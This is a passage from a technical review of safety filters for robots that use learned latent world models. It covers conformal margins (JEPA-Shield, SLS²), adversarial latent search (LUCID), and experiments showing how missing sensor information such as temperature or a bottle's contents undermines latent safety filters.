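Without the rule against unfamiliar latent states, the filter classified 38% of safe states as unsafe in the steering problem and 76% with the pushes. The adversary had found latent states that were likely under the model but could not occur, just as a planner finds actions whose value the model overestimates.

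In a simulated pouring task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied and were hidden from the robot. With a DreamerV3 task policy, LUCID reduced failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. A filter based on average outcomes had almost no effect. LUCID also helped when the physical properties were fixed, reducing failures to 18%, compared with 39% for the average-outcome filter. Some of the apparent randomness therefore came from the model and its limited observations.

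Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful recordings under 20 different physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the recordings never led to a failure, compared with 10 without a filter. The overall success rate rose only from 33% to 34%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts.

With the real egg, the researchers varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. LUCID's filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The researchers also used the adversary without a filter to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a robot policy. Picking the sequence with the best worst-case outcome raised the success rate from 35% to 70% over 20 trials, while picking by the model's ordinary predictions did not improve it.

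LUCID cannot prepare for an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent. For example, if the model was trained only on dry spatulas, the adversary has no plausible way to make the egg slip on oil.

### JEPA-Shield: margins in physical units

Latent distances have no units, so an engineer can't compare them with the gap between two parked trucks. Kim and colleagues convert predictions into positions and angles before checking them. JEPA-Shield works as follows:

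1. LeWorldModel predicts the latent states for a proposed sequence of actions, and a small network converts them into the vehicle's future positions and headings.
2. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image.
3. The shield puts a margin around each predicted position and heading, and checks that everything inside the margin satisfies the constraints.
4. It accepts the plan one block of actions at a time, for as long as the vehicle could still brake safely afterwards.

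To set the margins, Kim and colleagues compare predicted and actual motion on 1,000 held-out trajectories. The score for each trajectory is its largest error relative to a typical scale:

$$R = \max_{h,d} \frac{|\text{error}_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}},$$

where $h$ is the step, $d$ is a position coordinate or heading, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error at that step in the training data. Taking the maximum lets one threshold cover the whole plan. For a 5% miss rate, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the 951st smallest score, and the margin is $\hat{q}\,\sigma_{h,d}$. If $\hat{q}$ were 0.8 and the scale at some step were 0.5 m, the margin there would be 0.4 m.

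The researchers tested the system on 96 parking scenarios in each of three simulated settings. For a tractor with a trailer, a violation could be colliding, leaving the work area or jackknifing, in which the trailer folds against the tractor. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

| Version | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
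| Shield without margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty for predicted danger | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

The full system had no violations in 288 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer episodes had a violation. The margins raised the success rate because a small error in the predicted angle between tractor and trailer can put the trailer far from its predicted position, and the version without margins did not account for this.

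The guarantee has five conditions:

- The motion predictor and the scales must be "fixed independently of the calibration samples".
- The held-out samples and the new case must be "exchangeable under the same fixed query-generation procedure". This applies to the plan the shield finally keeps.
- The shield must start with a backup plan that passes its checks.
- Each constraint check "conservatively lower-bounds its corresponding physical constraint function". In practice, the image network must not miss an obstacle.
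- The vehicle must carry out the plan "without replanning".

If all five hold, the vehicle satisfies the constraints at the end of every action block in the plan with probability at least 95%.

The experiments did not meet the last condition, because the vehicle replanned after every block of 0.2 seconds. One successful parking manoeuvre with the trailer took 25.4 seconds, or 127 plans, so a 5% risk for each plan gives no useful limit on the risk for the whole manoeuvre.

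The exchangeability assumption is also doubtful, because the held-out trajectories used recorded actions, whereas the planner builds each tractor-trailer plan from 3,840 candidates and may favour those with unusually optimistic predictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover all candidates at once. The absence of violations is therefore better evidence that the system is safe than the theorem is.

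### Pixels to Proofs: margins in latent space

Nath and colleagues keep their margins in latent space, which suits objects such as ropes that are hard to describe by a few positions and angles. Their system, SLS², first calculates the one-step error $e$ for held-out transitions and gives each a score

$$r = e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e.$$

A network learns the matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$, which describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction for latent state $s$ and action $u$. Conformal prediction then sets the overall size of the margin. Limiting the miss rate at each step to $\delta/T$ keeps the total miss rate over $T$ steps within $\delta$. For a total of 5% over ten steps, the limit is 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 held-out transitions.

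The planner calculates how prediction errors could build up along the plan, given that the robot will correct its course. If each step can add 1 cm of error and nothing corrects it, the robot may be 10 cm off after ten steps. If the controller halves the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 2 cm. The possible deviations form a tube around the plan, and the planner requires the whole tube to stay in the safe region.

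The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that all latent states and actions stay inside their tubes. It has three conditions:

- At each step, the new error score "is exchangeable with the calibration scores".
- "The realized conformal error sets are contained in the SLS disturbance sets", so the planned margins must be large enough for the states the robot actually reaches.
- "The SLS controller is robustly correct for all disturbances" within those margins, in a linear approximation of the model around the plan.

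SLS² calculates its margins at the planned states, so the containment condition is an assumption about the states it actually reaches. The learned dynamics are also nonlinear, and the equation in the theorem has no term for the error of the linear approximation. Staying in the tube ensures safety only if the classifier correctly separates safe latent states from unsafe ones. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately, and $\delta$ does not include its possible misses.

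The table shows the share of runs without a violation in three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs per entry.

| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a forbidden range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks. The comparison with the latent safety filter is less informative because the filter may have been poorly trained. On the rope task, a planner that ignored the obstacle stayed safe in 54% of runs, a higher rate than with the filter. SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision, which is slow for a robot among moving people.

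### When the shield changes the data

A shield can undermine its own calibration, because its interventions take the robot to states unlike those in the held-out calibration data. Suppose a robot brakes hard in 2% of its calibration drives, with prediction errors of 40 cm, while the errors in all other drives are below 10 cm. A margin set to cover the error in 95% of these drives will be below 10 cm. If the shield then makes the robot brake hard in 30% of drives, the margin will be too small in at least 30% of drives, instead of the intended 5%.

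Cao and Bansal list this problem among the limitations of their method, since the calibration data may not contain recovery actions. An engineer could add drives in which the backup policy takes over, but recalibrating on them would produce a new threshold. This would change the point at which the backup policy intervenes, and so change the data again.

Adaptive conformal inference by itself does not require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run share of misses, which could all occur just before collisions. Cao and Bansal's upper limit on the radius also reintroduces the exchangeability assumption.

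Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from varied starting positions and goals, and they keep the planner's tubes within the region those data cover. This makes exchangeability more plausible but does not ensure it, because the planner may still visit some parts of the region far more often than the calibration drives did. Seo and Bajcsy expect their coverage guarantee to weaken as the adversary pushes predictions away from the calibration data. They suggest thresholds that adapt to the situation and detectors for implausible predictions.

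A more direct test is to run the complete system, with the shield on, from new starting positions and count the episodes with a violation. These episodes include the shield's effect on the robot's path, so the result applies to later episodes under the same conditions. However, confirming a low violation rate takes hundreds of episodes, and on a real robot each violation could cause damage.

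## When the latent state leaves out what safety depends on

A filter that compares predicted and observed latent states cannot detect an error in a variable that both leave out. A variable can be missing because the training objective does not penalize the encoder for dropping it, or because the robot's sensors never recorded it.

### What training objectives leave out

A model that learns by reconstructing images retains whatever takes up most of the image. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in DreamerV2 on simulated robot-arm tasks. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. In one task, where the arm had to pull up a lever, the standard model had learned a false link between the movements of the arm and the lever. It therefore predicted the wrong reward for an attempt in which the arm failed to lift the lever. Giving the reward loss 100 times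 its usual weight corrected the prediction.

A cost loss is probably at least as weak, since unsafe steps are rare. Removing the image loss doesn't solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on rewards alone, it learned less efficiently and its results varied widely. Their method adjusts the weights during training so that neither the image loss nor the reward loss dominates. It improved results on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points.

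The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against assuming that a feature irrelevant to reward is also irrelevant to safety. Hazards in Safety Gym, for example, matter for safety but don't affect reward. The warning applies especially to methods that remove detail on purpose.

### Methods that discard irrelevant detail

Moving backgrounds and other distractions can use up a visual model's capacity. One way to ignore them is to train the encoder with a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. In the version that *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes, the distance between two states under a given policy is

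$$d(s_i, s_j) = c_R\,|r_i - r_j| + c_T\, W_d(P_i, P_j),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $P$ is the distribution of next states, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Training makes the distances between latent states match $d$. States that function alike then collapse together, which makes the latent state insensitive to noise and distractions, as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, explain.

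The same property would remove Safety Gym's hazards from the latent state. Two states that differ only in whether a hazard lies on the robot's path have the same reward now and later, so the distance between them is zero. Using cost in place of reward would separate them, but only weakly if the hazard is far away. Suppose $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, and the robot will incur a single cost of 1 $k$ steps from now in one state and none in the other. The distance is then $0.9^k$, which is 0.35 for a hazard ten steps away and 0.04 for one thirty steps away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the reliance on fixed weights and replace them with weights that adapt during training.

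A cost-based metric would have two further weaknesses. First, it depends on the policy. If the robot always stops at the end of a corridor, the encoder may merge corridors that end in a wall with those that end in a drop, and a shield checking another step forward could not tell them apart. Second, if the recorded data contain no costs, every distance is zero, and the encoder can satisfy the objective by mapping all images to the same vector.

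Other methods sort information by whether the agent can control it. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the Denoised MDP method treats information as useful only if it is both controllable and related to reward. A Safety Gym gremlin is neither, since it moves on its own and doesn't affect the reward, but the robot still has to avoid it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) controls a robot using only the controllable part of the latent state. This works well for background noise, but according to the paper, the method cannot handle things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view.

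*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two criteria to divide the latent state into four groups, and predicts the reward from the two that are relevant to it. On tasks without distractions, the model scored 14% higher than the pretrained world model it started from. Dividing the latent state is safer than deleting parts of it, because a shield could still use the group that represents the gremlin.

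### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

No training objective can recover what the sensors never recorded. The designer of a Kalman filter can include temperature as a state variable even if no sensor measures it, and the filter then tracks the uncertainty of its estimate. A latent world model learns its variables from data, so it may not represent temperature at all.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish two ways that leaving safety information out of the latent state causes failures. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now, so the latent state merges safe states with unsafe ones. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens but cannot be reliably forecast from the observations, so the latent state merges states with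 different futures. Each gap breaks one of the two conditions for a sufficient abstraction.

### Wax on a hotplate

To create an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C. The arm carried an ordinary colour camera and an infrared camera, in whose images brightness shows temperature. The researchers recorded 180 trajectories in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control, and used the infrared images to label each moment as safe or unsafe.

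They then trained two RSSMs, one on colour images alone and one on colour and infrared images, and built a latent safety filter on each. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20 (85%).

The camera-only filter often intervened early enough, taking over at an average infrared wax brightness of 0.59, well below the 0.75 that marks overheating. But its backup policy usually left the pan where it was. Imagined rollouts suggest that this happened because the model made lifting the pan look as dangerous as leaving it. Over 16 steps, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of test cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. Both missed about the same number of real violations (1.8% and 2.0% of all cases). In one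 recorded lift, the camera-only model predicted overheating even though the lift kept the wax safe.

In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot circle, but colour images show it as burnt only after it leaves. The backup policy trained on colour images stopped inside the circle, which avoided images of a burnt vehicle but let the vehicle keep heating up. The policy trained on infrared images accelerated out of the circle before the vehicle overheated.

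Safety labels did not prevent either failure. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues used the loss from the safety labels to train the whole world model as well as the classifier. This pushed the encoder to represent temperature, but the colour images did not contain enough information about it.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before a robot acts, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

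$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, and $H(Y|X)$ is its entropy given the observation $X$. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a number between 0, when the observation gives no information about the label, and 1, when it determines the label.

A classifier can have high accuracy even when the observation reveals little about safety. If 10% of states are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time, although its answer carries no information. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, would be 50%.

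$H(Y|X)$ is hard to compute exactly, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output for each image. The probe's average loss, $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the correct label, is at least $H(Y|X)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The table includes their second task, in which the robot pours rice and has a touch sensor instead of an infrared camera.

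| Task and sensor | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

For wax, the colour camera's mutual information is barely a quarter of infrared's, even though its accuracy is 87%. These estimates are rough because the wax probe used only 40 trajectories, four of them for the final evaluation. A low value may also mean that the encoder stores the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

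The probe is also limited to one encoded image at a time. An RSSM has a memory too, so it could in principle estimate the temperature from how long the pan has been on the hotplate. The measure can therefore understate how much information about the present the whole latent state contains.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the prediction gap experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 trajectories, half of them with an empty bottle. A camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, which explains the mutual information of 0.962, but it does not show whether the bottle contains rice. The touch sensor on the robot's finger responds differently to full and empty bottles.

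In 50 trials with a filled bottle and no safety filter, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once. Yet touch has the lowest mutual information of the three rice entries in the table, because it reveals little about whether rice has already spilled. An engineer who chose sensors by this measure would leave touch out. Kim and colleagues instead detect prediction gaps by comparing the model's rollouts with what happened.

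They left the camera-only model as it was and used conformal prediction to set the risk at which a shield stops the pour. They calibrated this threshold on the 50 held-out spills, aiming to let through at most 12% of spills, which put it at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted risks. The shield with touch could accept pours with a predicted risk of up to 24%, but the camera-only shield had to refuse anything above 2%. The table shows how often the robot then completed the pour, in 50 trials per entry.

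| Bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled (the pour causes a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (the pour is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Calibration brought both shields close to the target spill rate of 12%. But the camera-only shield allowed pours from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, about as rarely as from a full one. If a model cannot distinguish the two bottles, its shield must allow pours from both at about the same rate, so a 12% limit on spills also limits harmless pours to about 12%.

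### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

An infrared camera may be too expensive or fragile to put on every robot, but a laboratory can use one during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. Its reconstruction loss is therefore lower when the latent state contains information that helps to predict temperature.

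| | Colour input | Colour input, trained to predict infrared | Colour and infrared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| F1 score of rollouts | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Infrared brightness at intervention | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

The F1 score combines the share of safe outcomes the model recognises with the share of its safety predictions that are right. As expected, the mutual information did not rise, because the model receives the same colour images as before. But its rollouts improved, and its backup policy always lifted the pan.

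A safety filter has to determine when to intervene and which action to take. The extra training seems to have helped with the choice of action, but it did not help with timing. A model can learn that wax heats up on the plate and cools above it without being able to tell how hot the wax is now. The filter took over at an average brightness of 0.52, or about 67 °C, and the temperature varied widely between trials. With infrared input, it took over later, at about 71 °C. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a better latent state from that of better predictions about actions.

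Lifting was the right response in every trial, so a filter that always lifted the pan immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20. The experiment did not test whether the robot could heat the wax properly before lifting the pan, and lifting too early defeats the purpose of heating it. With 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 80%. Kim and colleagues also chose the best-performing version of each backup policy from several saved during training, which probably raised all the results somewhat.

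This remedy works only if the camera images or the history of actions contain some information about the hidden variable. Training a model to predict touch from images would probably not have helped with the rice, because a full bottle and an empty one look the same.

A simulator can provide more information than any sensor. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of using this extra information when they developed PIGDreamer, a safe agent whose critics receive the true state during training. An agent that used the information only as a target to reconstruct from its ordinary observations improved marginally. An agent trained to copy a teacher with access to the true state did much worse, because the teacher's actions depended on facts that the agent could not observe.

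PIGDreamer trains a second latent state that receives the extra information, and trains the ordinary latent state to resemble it. Without this step, PIGDreamer did only slightly better than a version with no extra information, even though its critics still received the true state. The main benefit therefore came from a better latent state, and more accurate critics contributed less than expected from the theory behind the agent. The extra information did not help on every task.

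### When a hidden variable still allows a guarantee

Some missing variables do limited harm. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out which ones by examining how the hidden variable behaves over time. Let $h$ be a safety score that is negative in unsafe states. In one of their examples, a system has a visible variable $x_1$ and a hidden one $x_2$, and

$$h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - a\,x_2,$$

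where the dot means the rate of change. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, which stays at 0.5. The latent safety score, $1 - x_1$, therefore always reads 0.5. What happens to the true score depends on the damping $a$:

- With $a = 0.8$ and a starting value of at most 0.8, $x_2$ never exceeds 0.8. The true score stays at 0.1 or above, so the system is safe.
- With $a = 0.5$, $x_2$ approaches 1 and the true score approaches 0.
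- With $a$ at zero or below, $x_2$ grows without limit and the true score falls without limit.

In every case the latent model predicts $x_1$ perfectly. Safe and unsafe runs can produce the same latent states and actions, so no monitor that reads only these can tell them apart.

The general result uses the fiber of a latent state, which is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to it. The fiber defect is the largest amount by which the true safety score can fall below that of a chosen reference state on the same fiber. If the latent safety score never exceeds the true score of the reference state, and the filter keeps the latent score from falling too fast, then at every time

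$$h \ge -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest error of the latent model, $L$ is the steepness of the latent score, $\alpha$ sets how fast the filter lets the score approach zero, and $\bar{D}$ is the largest fiber defect. A designer can aim for safety by building this margin into the filter, provided that the filter can still enforce the stricter limit. Better predictions shrink only the first term.

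A finite margin may still be too large to be useful. If wax left on a hotplate levels off at 90 °C, the hidden temperature has a limit, but a filter that has to allow for 90 °C can never leave the pan on the plate.

Mootz and colleagues tested the two terms on a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the middle of a track. They trained 60 small encoders to compress the cart's and pole's four state variables into two numbers. Half of the encoders had an additional loss for recovering the cart's position. The safety score runs from 0 at the end of the track to 1 in the middle, and the additional loss reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The average model error was higher with the additional loss (1.29 compared with 0.96), so choosing encoders by model error would have favoured the ones with the larger fiber defect.

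With the usual settings, the estimated margin left some room for a safety guarantee for 29 of the 30 position-trained encoders, but for none of the 29 other encoders that kept the cart on the track. The estimates come from sampled states, so they don't prove safety. The encoders also received the true physical state instead of images.

### Three places for safety labels

Fiber defects require the true state, which a real robot doesn't have. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues replace them with a measure that needs only recorded transitions with safety labels. They use it to compare three designs, which differ in where the labels enter training:

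- **Frozen latent.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to detect hazards from its latent state.
- **Joint training.** A loss for predicting the safety labels is added to the world model's own loss, and the planner and the filter share the resulting latent state.
- **Separate encoder.** The world model stays as it is, and a second, smaller encoder learns from the safety labels alone.

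The measure is called overlap. It divides the latent states and actions into cells, so that similar ones fall into the same cell, and counts the safe transitions that share a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose 1,000 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first cell has 500 safe transitions and no hazards, the second has 300 safe transitions and one hazard, and the third has 200 safe transitions and 99 hazards. The overlap is 50%, because 500 of the safe transitions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded hazard must reject the second and third cells, and therefore half of the safe transitions. It can accept the first cell, so the bound is tight.

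The bound does not apply to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it was about 53% with 50 latent cells and 37% with 200. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution, but a single value means little on its own.

Mootz and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block is in a random place in each episode. Only the camera images show the block, while other sensors report the ball's position and speed. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

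| | Frozen latent | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (100 latent cells) | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes that ended in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

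The frozen latent did not represent the block at all, although the block was in the images. Its filter still met the 2% limit overall, because most hazards involve walls, and knowing the ball's position is enough to avoid them. But the filter accepted more than 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters allowed even fewer collisions, but they kept the ball from reaching most of its goals.

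The comparison does not isolate the effect of where the labels enter, because the designs also differed in other ways. The separate encoder was a convolutional network with a latent state of 20 numbers, while the other two designs used a vision transformer with a latent state of 192 numbers. The separate encoder also learned from an additional label, the time needed to brake. The results also depend on how the classifier was trained. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the information it needed, but it still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

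The world model's training in this test also favored leaving the block out of the latent state. The model was trained to predict its next latent state and to infer which actions the robot had taken, and encoding a block that never moves helps with neither task. A Dreamer model, which reconstructs images, might have kept the block in its latent state.

### A small safety encoder or a shared latent state

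A separate encoder does not have to share capacity with the planner's objective. Engineers can also replace the planner without retraining the encoder, but they would have to recalibrate the filter because a new planner proposes different hazardous actions. A small encoder also gives them fewer variables to check.

The weakness of this design is that it needs labelled failures. Based on the recorded hazard rate, the maze data contained about 16,000 hazards for training, all harmless because the ball was simulated. The Jenga experiment described earlier had only 90 failures. An encoder trained on so few labels may rely on accidental features of the recordings. A shared latent state can also learn from unlabelled images, and SafeDreamer's ablation suggests that cost labels alone are not enough when the agent has to find hazards in camera images.

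A separate encoder may also drop variables that matter for later steps. In the maze, each label already included whether the ball would hit something while braking, so the encoder's latent state did not have to predict later ones. A filter that looks further ahead needs a latent state that does, and a narrow training signal can easily remove a variable needed for this, as when AnySafe's projector lost the car's heading. If the safety rule changes, a shared latent state may already contain what the new rule requires, but an encoder trained on the old labels probably does not.

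Joint training gave a poor result, but it might do better with a larger weight on the label loss. Mootz and colleagues report only a weight of one, while the lever task improved when the reward loss had a weight of 100. For a simulated robot with plenty of labelled failures, the maze results favour a separate encoder. For a physical robot with few failures, a separate encoder could also train on unlabelled data, for example by predicting infrared images or its own next latent state. The encoder would then stay independent of the planner without relying on safety labels alone.
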